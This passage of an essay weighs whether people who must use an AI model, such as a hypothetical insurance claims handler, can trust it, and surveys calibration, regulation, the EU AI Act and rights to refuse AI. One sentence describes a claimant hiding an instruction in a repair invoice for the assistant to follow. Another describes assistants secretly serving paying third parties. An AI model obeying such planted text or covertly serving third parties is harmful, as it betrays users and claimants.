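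O'Neill notes that people tell pollsters they distrust many institutions and then go on using them, perhaps because they have little choice. She finds that explanation unconvincing where alternatives exist, since people who seriously distrust tap water boil it or buy bottled water. In the full text of her BBC lecture *Spreading Suspicion* (2002), she contrasts this with things nobody can opt out of, such as the air, the police, the legal system and the currency. She concludes that when people have no choice, their behaviour is equally poor evidence of trust and of mistrust.

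The claim is that reliance without a choice is not evidence of trust. A person who cannot avoid the police may trust them completely, but calling them after a burglary doesn't prove it. Likewise, Ruth's use of the assistant doesn't prove that she trusts it. Her employer may not learn much from her complaints either, because, as O'Neill points out, people with alternatives often keep using what they say they distrust.

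Ruth still has some choices, however. If she stays late to read water files but passes the car claims unread, that is better evidence of her opinion of the assistant than the usage log or her complaints. O'Neill's test can still work under a mandate if applied to decisions that the mandate leaves open.

In *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, Pettit (2004) says that we trust someone in the full sense when we show that we rely on them and expect this to give them more reason to prove reliable. We may expect that effect because we believe they are trustworthy, or because we think they want the good opinion that trust expresses.

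Lack of choice seems to weaken one reason for trusting people, which is that they want to be well thought of. A surgeon at the only hospital in an area, for example, knows that her patients would have come to her whatever they thought of her, so their coming doesn't show that they think well of her. But a decent surgeon may take more care with people because they have nowhere else to go. On Pettit's account, then, her patients can still have grounds to trust her, but they need to believe that she is decent, not merely that she enjoys being well thought of.

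### Trust in people we cannot leave

The surgeon's patients are a problem for the claim that trust requires a choice. A patient may know that she is skilled and conscientious, rely on her without anxiety, and feel betrayed if he later learns that she operated drunk. It would be odd to deny that he trusted her, even though the next hospital was too far away to be an option.

Small children are an even harder case for this view, because they cannot choose other parents and do not weigh up whether to rely on the ones they have. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two views of trust. On the predictive view, trust is a rational choice based on the likely outcomes. On the affective view, trust comes before deliberation and is a condition of acting within a community at all, as among friends or between parents and children. People hardly notice this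 sort of trust until something goes wrong. If this is trust, then trust does not require a decision, so it can hardly require a range of options.

Someone who thinks that trust must be free could answer that a small child depends on its parents without yet trusting them. That may be right about infants, but it does not explain the patient's case. A better answer is that trust requires freedom of attitude. The patient could not choose his surgeon, but he was free to doubt her. This answer saves the requirement but makes it irrelevant to exclusion costs, which restrict what people do and leave them free to doubt.

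Hieronymi's account implies the same about the patient. He trusts the surgeon fully if her competence and good will are his reasons for believing that she will operate well. His lack of alternatives is not one of those reasons, but it does not undermine them. Hieronymi's argument therefore supports the modest claim but not the stronger one.

Lack of choice does not lead to distrust either. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that distrust is more than the absence of trust, since we may neither trust nor distrust a person. It adds that we can be forced to rely on people we distrust, and that we then try to keep them at as safe a distance as we can. *Trust without Reliance* (2017) argues that people can also trust without relying at all. If so, reliance is not a requirement for trust, and an employer who compels it has not met even one condition that trust always needs.

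### Is AI the right kind of thing to trust?

Some philosophers would have a simpler reason to deny that Ruth trusts the assistant, which is that it is not a person. Paaßen and colleagues report the argument that trust in a machine is a category mistake. On this argument, genuine trust belongs to a moral practice in which people recognise one another as persons and can wrong one another. Machines do not take part in that practice, so it makes no sense to feel betrayed by a car. People can only rely on a machine, by acting on the probability that it will work. Some critics add that talk of "trustworthy AI" is a marketing ploy.

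This argument does not depend on whether the user has a choice. If it is sound, a programmer who freely chooses a coding assistant and loves it does not trust it any more than Ruth trusts hers.

One reply is that AI systems are more than simple artefacts. Relying on an AI for medical advice seems different from relying on a boat to stay afloat, and conversational assistants are easier to treat as persons than cars are. Paaßen and colleagues mention this reply but also warn that talk of trusting AI may encourage people to see it as more human than it is. The reply explains why a user might take the participant stance towards an assistant, but it does not show that the stance is appropriate, since people can also feel betrayed by things that never owed them anything.

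A more promising reply is that the trust is really in people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Katherine Hawley holds that to trust someone is to believe that they have a commitment to do something and that they will do it, whatever their motive. A vendor can commit, for example, to testing the assistant on policy exclusions before each update, and Ruth can trust it to do so. It is much less clear whether the assistant itself can have commitments. The encyclopedia also reports that most philosophers would accept talk of trust in robots or institutions only if such trust shares important features with trust between people.

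If trust in AI is really trust in the vendor, Ruth needs to know about the vendor. She can learn from the assistant's record on car claims how often it is right, but not whether the vendor would warn her company about a fault that might lose the vendor the contract. She could judge the product accurately and still be badly mistaken about the vendor.

### What healthy distrust adds

Paaßen and co-authors think that researchers on trustworthy AI have focused too much on how to earn people's trust and too little on when people should withhold it. They propose the term "healthy distrust" for a justified, careful stance towards certain uses of AI. This distrust is often directed at the use of a system in a particular social setting, not just at the system itself.

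Their main example, which is close to Ruth's line of work, is a health insurer that uses a system to score people's risk of future illness, and raises their premiums or refuses them cover based on the score. Even if independent agencies have certified that the system meets every technical and legal requirement, a policyholder may still have good reasons to distrust it, and better engineering would not remove them all. The insurer makes money if the scores are too high, the policyholder cannot see how the system works, and perhaps a machine should never make such decisions.

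Part of the proposal overlaps with calibration by task. Paaßen and colleagues think it appropriate to trust a system on the tasks its developers trained it for and to distrust it on others, much as Ruth does with car and water claims. They describe this as trust and distrust existing side by side. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists as fairly uncontroversial the point that nobody can trust and distrust the same person about the same matter, but the two don't conflict if the matters differ.

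Calibration leaves out the question of whose interests a system serves. One of Ruth's customers could know that the assistant is right on 95% of car claims and still distrust the company's use of it, because the company saves money on every claim it wrongly refuses. The customer did not choose the assistant and never sees its recommendation. She could not tell from a more accurate estimate of its error rate whether the company looks as hard for wrongful refusals as for wrongful payments.

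Distrust can also be useful to people who cannot leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Meena Krishnamurthy's account of distrust, which she developed from the political writings of Martin Luther King Jr. She defines distrust as a confident belief that others will not act justly, and argues that it can move people to resist tyranny. In less serious situations, this kind of distrust might similarly lead an insurance customer to appeal against a refusal, or Ruth to complain about her targets.

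Distrust of a company can turn into a false belief about its system. Paaßen and colleagues say that the insurer's incentive to overestimate risks may justify the policyholder's distrust, even if the insurer does not actually overestimate them. That seems right if her distrust makes her vigilant. But if she concludes that her own score must be too high and ignores an accurate warning about her heart, she has made an ordinary calibration error and will face its effects even though she had good reasons for suspicion.

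### What the argument leaves of calibration

The argument that Ruth's reliance isn't trust does little to weaken the argument for calibrating it, because both rest on the premise that a reason to use something is not evidence that it works. Anyone who accepts Hieronymi's argument should therefore want to estimate reliability separately from the downsides of refusing, as in the decision model.

Her argument does count against the phrase "calibrated trust", but it does so even when users rely on an assistant willingly. Hieronymi observes that if we believe a friend only because her statements have proved to be reliable evidence, we are treating her "like a good thermometer" and not trusting her. People who calibrate their reliance on an assistant treat it in roughly this way. Advising them to check its work is not advising them to trust it either, because trust involves accepting some risk,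 and the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that, beyond a certain point, the more we monitor people the less we trust them. So a freelance adjuster who used the same assistant, knew its error rates and read every water file would be well calibrated, but by this standard she would not trust it, even if she had chosen it freely.

Designers could respond by dropping the word "trust" and speaking of estimates of reliability. Most of the practical advice would survive the change.

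The argument also leaves a gap between reasons and causes. Ruth cannot believe the assistant for the reason that believing it earns her a bonus, but the bonus might still affect what she believes. She might dwell on the assistant's successes, or stop looking for mistakes that she has no time to correct. Hieronymi allows that people can cause themselves to believe things, and says only that a rational person who recognises such a cause will lose the belief, but Ruth may never recognise it. Experiments are needed to find out whether pressure distorts people's judgement in this way, because analysing the concept of trust cannot settle it.

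Hieronymi accepts that people can be betrayed by someone they never trusted, such as a "dastardly politician". So even on this view, a vendor that lied about its error rates could not defend itself by pointing out that Ruth had always had doubts. In Hieronymi's example, the person who told her secret despite such doubts can at least console herself that the decision was her own. That would be little comfort to Ruth, because her employer decided what would happen to her if she refused.

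## The view that providers and governments must carry the burden

Ruth's employer decided what would happen if she refused to use the assistant, and the vendor decided how carefully to handle policy exclusions. Some writers conclude that trying to change users' attitudes is pointless when users cannot stop using an assistant. They argue that the people who control the assistant should make it worth relying on, and that governments should make sure they do.

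The decision model gives this view some support. When refusing and checking were both costly, the calibrated user and her overconfident colleague both averaged −10 per output. If the vendor raised the assistant's accuracy from 60% to 90%, both would average 9 − 4 = 5, a gain of 15 per output, regardless of how accurate they thought the assistant was.

### Schneier's argument

The computer security writer Bruce Schneier (2023) makes the political case in his talk *AI and Trust*. He separates interpersonal trust, which depends on knowing a friend's intentions, from social trust, which is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave predictably. Morals and reputation support interpersonal trust, while laws and security technologies support social trust. People can ask a friend to carry a parcel across town, but a worldwide delivery service requires social trust.

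His argument has four steps.

1. People sometimes have to rely on the powerful, such as the only police force in town or a company with no viable rival.
2. The companies that control AI will be in the same position.
3. Those companies maximise profit, and they can profit from spying on users and manipulating them, so the market alone will not make their AI trustworthy.
4. Governments create social trust elsewhere, through contract law and safety codes for instance, so they must create it here by regulating the companies.

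Schneier first says that people are forced to trust the powerful, then corrects himself and says that they have no choice but to "entrust" themselves to the powerful. The correction fits Hieronymi's distinction between trusting and entrusting. But Schneier also expects many users to have no doubts about their assistants, because an assistant that talks like a person is easy to mistake for a friend. He calls such assistants double agents because they appear to work for the user but also work for their owners. For example, a chatbot might recommend a hotel because the hotel paid the chatbot's developer.

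Schneier (2025) restates the argument in a column with the same title, but says slightly more cautiously that people will lack a choice "in many instances". He adds that an honest company is not enough, because outsiders can tamper with its system. For example, a claimant might hide an instruction in a repair invoice, and Ruth's assistant might follow it. She could hardly guard against that by changing how much she trusts the assistant overall.

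The third step is the easiest to dispute, because competing vendors have a reason to make their products accurate if dissatisfied buyers can leave. In the model, an exclusion cost weakens that reason. A refusal cost of 20 lowered the accuracy threshold for unchecked use from 80% to 40%, so a vendor could let accuracy halve without losing a user who never checks.

The buyer, however, is Ruth's employer, which can change vendors and probably would if the assistant paid too many bad claims. It has less reason to leave over wrongful refusals, which save it money unless customers appeal. Competition may therefore correct errors that cost the buyer money but not those that harm other people. Data portability rules, which let users take their records to a rival, would not change this for Ruth's customers. Schneier's claim about markets is too sweeping, but it is plausible for errors such as wrongful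 refusals.

### Duties like those of doctors and lawyers

A fiduciary has a legal duty to act in another person's interests, as a doctor does for a patient or a lawyer for a client. Schneier wanted similar duties for companies that hold the personal data AI assistants depend on, though he left this proposal out of the 2025 version. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), which considers conversational assistants as fiduciaries, traces such duties to an imbalance in expertise that could let the professional take advantage of the client. This reasoning applies even if the client had no choice, and a patient with only one surgeon within reach needs the duty more, if anything.

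*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies four duties to the developers of AI assistants: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Under the duty of loyalty, developers should use their control over an assistant's features to serve its users. They should not put engagement or profit ahead of users' welfare when making design choices. A developer that took undisclosed payments to recommend certain hotels would clearly breach this duty.

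Loyalty is harder to define for Ruth's vendor, because Ruth uses the assistant, her employer pays for it, and a policyholder loses most when it wrongly refuses a claim. A vendor loyal only to the employer might tune the assistant towards refusals. A vendor loyal to Ruth would warn her about water damage, but might still do nothing for the policyholder, who is neither its user nor its client. Fiduciary duties are therefore a better fit for an assistant that manages its user's affairs than for a workplace tool that helps decide what happens to others.

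### Transparency and public models

Schneier also wants laws that make companies disclose when they use AI, how they trained it and what biases it has. In the later version, he adds minimum security standards and limits on how far assistants may spy on and manipulate users. Disclosure alone would not free anyone to leave. If the vendor had to reveal that it had tuned the assistant to favour refusals, Ruth would still have to use it, but a regulator could act on the information and a customer could cite it in an appeal. In both versions, he says such laws need a way to detect breaches and penalties large enough to change what companies do.

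Schneier's other remedy is the public model, which a university, a non-profit group or a government would build and individuals could run for themselves. He requires political accountability, so that the builders have to respond to what the public wants, and universal access. A company's model does not qualify just because it is free to use, a government has licensed it, or it is open source. He intends public models to counterbalance commercial ones, not replace them.

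A public model would give people who distrust every commercial vendor another option. It would not help people who want to avoid AI altogether, who would need a right to a human alternative. Public ownership also would not remove every conflict of interest, since a benefits office that used a public model to assess applications would still save money on each one it wrongly refused.

### Competence and alignment

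A government that wants assistants to be trustworthy has to know what to require. Manzini and colleagues, who all worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, argue that users are justified in trusting an assistant only if they have good evidence that both the assistant and its developer are competent and aligned with the user's values and interests.

| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Can do what it is supposed to do | Fits the user's values and interests |
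| Developer | Has the skill to build a capable assistant | Has the skill, motives and commitments to build an aligned one |

Two of their examples show why the developer needs separate attention. A medical assistant trained further on a forum where lay people discuss their symptoms may give convincing but unsafe advice, although its developer meant no harm. A travel assistant that favours airlines and hotels that have paid for access to the user works as its developer intended. Better engineering would fix the first assistant but might only make the second more effective at steering customers. Users struggle to tell which problem they face because developers know far more about what an assistant optimises for and how it has been tested.

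Manzini and colleagues also recognise that refusal can be costly. If assistants come to control access to health care or government benefits, people who distrust a good assistant and refuse to use it could fall further behind. Manzini and colleagues expect this distrust to be more common in some groups, such as older people and communities that earlier technology has disadvantaged. These people may have learned caution from experience. It seems fairer to ask providers for evidence that would address their caution than to tell them to be more trusting.

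### Evidence at three levels

The proposed evidence concerns the design of the assistant, the practices of the organisation that develops it, and governance by third parties.

At the design level, Manzini and colleagues ask developers to invest in safety and alignment research, evaluate assistants throughout development and monitor them after release. Developers should also study how people respond to an assistant, through experiments, interviews and observation, because features such as an "expert" label can lead users to overrate it. Ruth's vendor would then have to find out how often the assistant misreads an exclusion and how often claims handlers notice. Human-like behaviour can be acceptable if it creates no false beliefs, as when a friendly manner encourages a child to work with an AI tutor.

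Good design is not enough, because large models can behave unexpectedly and developers cannot foresee every use. Assistants also gather sensitive information, so users depend on how the company behaves. The company should therefore publish its principles, set up internal review, adopt a framework for testing risks and employ testers independent of the people building the product. It should also make claims precise enough to be proved false. For example, others could disprove "Our assistant misread fewer than 5% of the exclusions in this set of claims" if they can examine the set, whereas "Our assistant reads policies responsibly" is too vague to disprove.

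Manzini and colleagues accept that commercial pressure can undermine all of this. Companies may have legitimate reasons to keep some safety information secret, and the field lacks settled standards. They also report that companies can improve their reputation as soon as they sign up to a commitment, and often face few consequences for breaking it. So a published charter is weak evidence unless someone outside the company can enforce it.

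In third-party governance, regulators, standards bodies, auditors and professional associations should check that companies' own monitoring is sound, hold the companies to account, and give users ways to be heard and to seek redress. The main difficulty is that several firms share responsibility. A company that develops a general model may not foresee what others will build on it, while a company that builds an assistant may have no access to the underlying model. In Ruth's office, the employer also shares responsibility because it sets the targets.

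### Confidence instead of trust

Evidence of this sort reduces the need for trust. Following earlier philosophers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish trust from confidence, which they describe as "assured reliance". A patient who knows nothing about a doctor's motives may still have confidence in the doctor, because the patient believes that professional norms, certification and law govern how doctors behave. Confidence in this sense is close to what Schneier calls social trust. By this reasoning, people who cannot judge the motives of those they depend on should have guarantees, especially if the two sides' interests may conflict.

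Confidence suits people who cannot leave because they can have it without knowing the vendor's motives. Ruth knows little about those motives, but she could know that the law required the vendor to test every update on policy exclusions and that an inspector had seen the results. Unlike her bonus, this would be evidence that the assistant works. By Hieronymi's standard, it would be a reason to believe the assistant's output, not merely to act on it.

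The obvious reply is that assurance only moves the calibration problem. An auditor has to estimate how reliable the assistant is, and Ruth still has to decide how far to rely on the auditor. O'Neill pointed out that no chain of guarantees is complete.

Moving the problem can still make it easier to solve. An auditor can demand the vendor's records and test the assistant on behalf of every user. The 352 error-free checks in Lijo's example are a heavy burden for one worker but a small one for an auditor acting for ten thousand. An auditor whom the vendor does not pay also loses nothing by reporting that the assistant is bad, whereas Ruth loses £100 by refusing it. But an auditor's mistake misleads all ten thousand users at once, so people like Ruth who notice faults for themselves are still useful.

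Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, object to treating trustworthiness as something an authority can certify. They argue that compliance schemes favour the perspectives of institutions and developers, and that users often have little choice, voice or recourse. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. They want developers to work with communities over the long term and record whom they consulted and how those people's values shaped the system.

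This is a good objection to the claim that certificates create trust. It has less force against an appeal to confidence, which doesn't depend on that claim. Consultation could still improve the rules, since policyholders know better than auditors how a wrongful refusal affects a family with a flooded kitchen. But people who are consulted and then ignored need a remedy, which again requires regulators and courts.

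### What EU law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts some of these ideas into law. It sets separate duties for providers, who develop AI systems or have them developed and put them on the market, and deployers, who use the systems in their work. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, and according to the law firm Cooley the changes took effect on 27 July 2026.

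| Duty | Who bears it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Support the AI literacy of staff | Providers and deployers | Since 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | Providers | From 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I |
| Assign competent overseers with authority and support | Deployers of high-risk systems | From the same two dates |

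Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) explains that the literacy duty originally required organisations to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" as far as they could. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Parliament and Council cited the burden on smaller firms as one reason for the change. National market surveillance authorities enforce the duty, and the law firm Covington reported that enforcement would begin on 3 August 2026.

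The duty covers staff and others who operate AI on an organisation's behalf, so it does not help someone who consults a chatbot at home. It would help Ruth only a little, even if she worked in the EU. Training might confirm that she should read the water files, but her targets would still leave her time for only 10 of the 40.

*Article 14*, the human oversight rule in the European Commission's online guide to the AI Act, requires providers to enable overseers to understand a high-risk system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely on output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system "in any particular situation". *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Employers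 must tell workers before introducing a high-risk system. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must also tell those people that the systems are in use.

A calibrated user who cannot refuse the tool needs the power to overrule particular outputs. If these rules covered Ruth, a company that withheld her bonus whenever she disagreed with the assistant would struggle to show that she had real authority to overrule it. A target that left her no time to read might still be allowed, since Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, but the provider does not set Ruth's targets.

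The rules may well not cover her anyway. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not claims for cars or water damage. The amended Act also exempts systems from the high-risk rules if they are on the market before those rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

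Human oversight can also give false comfort. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a speaker who complains that too many people see oversight as a "panacea". Overseers do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because they cannot see how a model reached its result. The clinician in Huang and co-authors' example had about a 9% chance of catching an AI error. An insurer could name Ruth as its overseer and then blame her for mistakes she had little chance of finding. Article 14 partly accounts for this by treating oversight as a safeguard against risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements.

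Schneier criticises lawmakers for regulating AI systems instead of the people behind them. That criticism is hard to reconcile with these duties, which all fall on providers or deployers. With some exceptions, the Omnibus also makes the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of providers whose assistants run on their own general-purpose models. The Office can inspect premises, order access to systems, appoint independent auditors and impose fines, including periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover. These powers are much like the detection and punishment that Schneier asks for, though national authorities would normally supervise a deployer such as Ruth's employer.

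His own doubt about governments is more troubling, because he concedes that they already have difficulty regulating corporations. He replies that they have to regulate AI anyway, which is a reason to try but doesn't show that regulation will work. Under the EU's earlier timetable, the whole Act would have applied by August 2027, but the Parliament and Council postponed the main high-risk duties after delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement bodies. In the meantime, users who cannot leave still have to find many errors themselves.

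### Errors that general rules miss

Even well-enforced rules mostly concern a system's general performance. An inspector could truthfully certify the overall accuracy of Ruth's assistant without revealing its poor record on water damage. A regulator can reduce this problem by requiring separate results for each kind of task. The duty to help overseers understand a system's limitations could support such a requirement.

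Providers can tell Ruth where errors are common and make each one easier to find, for instance by showing the exclusion clause beside the recommendation. In the model, they can raise *d*, the chance that a check finds an error, and lower *v*, the cost of checking. But a certificate can't establish whether the assistant has misread the policy in front of her. Ruth still has to make the final judgement, so she needs the time and authority to do it.

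### Whether protected users check less

Users who know that a regulator has approved an assistant may stop looking for its mistakes, and sometimes they should. In the model, the user with a checking cost of 2 checks when the assistant is 60% accurate, and averages 0.8. If regulation raises accuracy to 95%, a check would save her 1.6 on average, which is less than the checking cost, so she rightly stops checking and averages 7.5.

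Approval may raise her opinion of the assistant by more than it raises the assistant's accuracy. Suppose accuracy improves only to 70%, but an official label persuades her that it is 95%. She stops checking and averages 7 − 12 = −5, which is worse than she did with the less accurate assistant. If she had kept checking, she would have averaged 2.6. Regulators can lower this risk by publishing error rates instead of a pass mark, and by testing how people behave after seeing the label.

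Compensation for errors could have a similar effect. If the vendor had to repay 35 of the 40 that the user loses by each error, a check at 60% accuracy would save her only 1.6, so she would stop checking. The vendor would then have a strong reason to reduce errors, which it is better placed to do than she is. But this works only for losses that money can make up for, and a vendor cannot repay a patient for a fatal delay in treatment.

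Less checking also means fewer people notice new faults. To make up for this, Ruth's employer could have claims handlers read a random sample of files in full, including car claims they would otherwise accept unread, and count that work towards the bonus.

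## Two remedies for exclusion: protecting refusal and widening access

If Ruth's company had staff read a random sample of files, it would catch some new faults, but this wouldn't help a customer who wanted no AI involved in her claim. Suppose Joan's kitchen has flooded. She has heard about wrongful refusals and wants a person to decide her claim, but the company accepts claims only through an online form that feeds the assistant. If she won't use the form, she must pay for the repairs herself.

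People who agree that Joan has been badly treated disagree about the remedy. Some want to make it easier to refuse AI, for instance by requiring the company to accept claims by post and have a person decide them. Others want to give her an assistant that she can afford, understand and use safely, because people who go without AI miss its benefits.

### Kloza's argument for a right not to use the internet

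The legal case for protecting refusal grew out of a debate about the internet. In 2012 the legal scholars Paul De Hert and Dariusz Kloza argued for protecting internet access at the highest legal level. Kloza then argued for protecting the choice not to use the internet in *It's All About Choice* (2021), a post on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog. He developed the idea in a journal article, *The right not to use the internet* (2024).

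Kloza writes that people once chose whether to go online, but by 2021 some banking services, travel forms and applications for social assistance were available mainly or only online. People therefore had to use the internet to exercise their rights or carry out their duties. He calls this a de facto obligation because no law requires it, but life without a connected phone has become unduly hard. He argues that it is often unfair because it deprives people of a choice and applies even to people who lack the money or skill to comply.

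The European Convention on Human Rights does not mention any of this, so Kloza looks for cases in which the European Court of Human Rights stopped a state from imposing a particular behaviour or means of doing something. In a 1993 case about compulsory membership of an association as a condition of practising an occupation, the court held that freedom of association includes the freedom not to join. In a later case, about a prisoner who wanted legal information from the internet, it protected a particular means of getting information. Kloza asks whether forcing a means on someone could also breach freedom of expression. He also reports a contrary decision, in which the former European Commission of Human Rights found no violation in a school's compulsory uniform.

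These cases are analogies, and Kloza mostly uses them to raise questions. He thinks using the internet should remain optional, which a state could ensure by keeping an alternative open. Otherwise, he suggests, the state might have to show that the obligation to use the internet is lawful, has a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim.

### Are existing rights enough?

Kużelewska, Malinowski and Tomaszuk (2025), in *Human Rights and Digital Choice*, agree that people who stay offline need protection, but think a separate human right is unnecessary and, for now, unrealistic. They argue that the rights to privacy, autonomy, free expression and equal treatment already provide this protection, and that courts can adapt them to new circumstances.

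They add that human rights are supposed to be universal, whereas many people, including most of the population of Africa, still have no internet access to refuse. This is a weak reason, because people without access are among the first to suffer when an office closes its counter, so they need an offline service at least as much as Europeans who dislike smartphones.

Relying on existing rights is also difficult. The right to privacy covers only serious interference, so Joan would have to show that the online form did more than annoy her. A court would then weigh her interest against aims such as lower costs or less fraud, and ask whether an alternative such as a telephone line could achieve them with less intrusion.

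The most helpful ruling that Kużelewska, Malinowski and Tomaszuk discuss came from France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État. In June 2022 it considered a rule that made certain immigration applications online-only. The court found no general right to a paper procedure, but held that the administration must support people who lack equipment or skills and offer another route to those who cannot apply online. The government had done neither, so the court found the requirement illegal.

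This ruling protects people who cannot use a digital service much more than people who would rather not use one. Joan has a laptop and can fill in a form, so her doubts about the assistant would probably not entitle her to another route.

Dao (2026), in *The Right to Remain Offline in the Digital Transformation Era*, compares the EU with Vietnam and finds that binding EU law contains no right to remain offline that a person could enforce in court. Protection therefore depends largely on the member states. Kużelewska, Malinowski and Tomaszuk overstate their case when they conclude that people already have a human right not to use digital services, because existing rights can support a legal argument but do not guarantee an offline alternative such as a staffed telephone line.

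Some regions have gone further. Kużelewska, Tomaszuk and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Citizenship and the Right Not to Use the Internet*, describe a 2021 decree in Wallonia, Belgium, that keeps every administrative procedure available on paper for users who ask for it. They also report that some Swiss cantons amended their constitutions in 2023 and 2024 to stop governments from offering services only digitally. Such laws help people who simply prefer paper, but they govern public administration and so would not cover Joan's private insurer. Kużelewska, Tomaszuk and colleagues would also require essential private services, such as banks, utilities and health care, to offer non-digital access without extra fees or delays.

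### Why a paper form does not keep AI out

Kloza's complaint about unfairness applies easily to AI, and he himself extends it to any obligation to use technologies, "old or new ones". His remedy is harder to apply. If Joan could send her claim by post, she would avoid the internet, but the company could still scan her letter and run it through the assistant. A version of this problem already exists in Vietnam, where Dao reports that people must verify an electronic identity account even for procedures that are nominally offline.

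A right that covered AI would therefore have to restrict what the company does with Joan's letter. Shany's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* proposes something closer to what Joan wants, but interacting with a person is not the same as having a person decide. The company could have a sympathetic person talk to her and then read out the assistant's recommendation.

Ruth would need a different right, because she objects to using the assistant, whereas Joan objects to its part in a decision about her. *The Right to Refuse AI* (2026) argues for legal recognition of refusal on three grounds: protecting the environment, human dignity in care, and freedom of thought. It gives particular weight to ethical and professional objections. A nurse could presumably cite any of the three grounds to refuse to use an AI system at work, while a patient might rely mainly on dignity.

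None of these arguments shows that a human would decide better. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) complains that debates about AI rarely compare the automated system with the human who would replace it. Lobel argues that fairness and welfare will sometimes require the law to speed up automation, and even to prohibit human intervention.

In Ruth's office, the value of a right to a human decision depends on the type of claim. The assistant rarely errs on cars, so a customer with a dented bumper would gain little, and a tired or biased handler might well do worse than the assistant. Joan would gain a great deal because her claim is for water damage, but not if the company assigned it to a handler with no time to read it.

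### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is the closest thing in EU law to a right to a human decision. As adopted in 2016, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

The exceptions are wide. An organisation may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

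If Joan lived in the EU, an automatic refusal to pay for her kitchen would probably be significant enough to count. The insurer would probably argue that the decision was not *solely* automated, because Ruth made it. The EU's Court of Justice made this kind of defence harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to deal with someone. Joan could argue by analogy that the assistant's recommendation was the real decision if Ruth accepted it unread, as she does with most water claims. But Joan would have trouble proving that Ruth did so, since she cannot see the recommendation or Ruth's targets.

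Article 22 does not help Ruth refuse the assistant, because it protects people from certain decisions about them and does not cover the tools that staff must use to make decisions about others.

### Two exemptions from using AI at work

In the United States, a few workers have obtained permission not to use AI at all. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to accommodate sincere religious beliefs and practices, including those of some non-theistic belief systems, unless this would cause undue hardship. Mollman (2026), in *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?*, explains that the Supreme Court made it harder for employers to deny accommodations in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023). They must now show that the accommodation would substantially increase their costs, given the nature and size of their business.

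Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina and a Unitarian Universalist, obtained an accommodation in May 2026. According to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights, she argued that using AI conflicted with her faith's emphasis on the inherent worth of every person, and cited ethical and environmental concerns.

Her example inspired David Durman, a humanist who edits grant applications at the University of Kentucky. *As bosses push workers to use AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the university had no AI mandate, but Durman had noticed "mounting suggestions" about using the tools and wanted to act before they became a requirement. He applied in August 2026 with help from the American Humanist Association. The university met with him to discuss his beliefs and approved the request on 25 September.

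Both employers agreed to the requests, so no court ruled on either and neither case sets a legal precedent, as Nugent (2026) notes in *The right to not use AI at work*. Nugent describes the cases as bosses and staff agreeing on how to do jobs. Courts have considered religious objections to other technology. The law firm Ogletree Deakins cites a verdict of nearly $600,000, upheld on appeal, for an evangelical Christian employee. This appears to be the case against the coal company Consol Energy, whose employee objected to a hand scanner that recorded attendance. The verdict suggests that a court could take an objection to AI seriously, but it doesn't show how a court would weigh the cost to an employer whose work depends on AI.

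Durman's exemption is also narrow, excusing him only from personally using AI to do his work. Mollman reports that the university may still expect him to attend meetings that involve AI, work with colleagues who use it and submit material through websites that use it. The university may also review the exemption as the technology and his duties change.

Durman thinks that handing over any decision-making, or any interpretation of the world, weakens his ability to act for human well-being, a concern that has little to do with error rates. Nugent replies that he could look at AI output and apply his own judgement to it. Defenders of calibration would give him roughly the same advice, but it does not address his objection, because a perfectly accurate assistant would take over just as much of his thinking.

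Ruth, by contrast, objects to the assistant because it misreads exclusions, and would gladly use it if it read them correctly. Osmonbekov reports that federal guidance distinguishes sincere religious beliefs from personal preferences and from political or economic views. The law firm Seyfarth says in *Handling Religious Objections to AI Use* that an employer may have grounds to question a worker's sincerity if the worker first complains about the learning curve and raises religion only after finding out that the tool is compulsory. So Title VII can protect a worker who refuses AI on religious grounds, however well it works, but not one who refuses it because of good evidence that it works badly.

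Workers with secular objections may do better as a group. Stinson's *AI and the Workplace* notes that American unions have negotiated contracts requiring employers to bargain over AI. Employees who discuss their concerns about AI with each other may have legal protection even without a union. In an American office, Ruth and her colleagues could perhaps object jointly to a target that leaves no time for reading. Any protection would cover their complaint, but would not entitle any of them to stop using the assistant.

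### The case for widening access

Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini, Geoff Keeling and colleagues (2024) include a chapter on access and opportunity in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length report from Google DeepMind and its collaborators. The chapter starts from the premise that assistants could give important opportunities to people who have access to them. If assistants are scarce, or work well only for some people, they will add to existing inequality.

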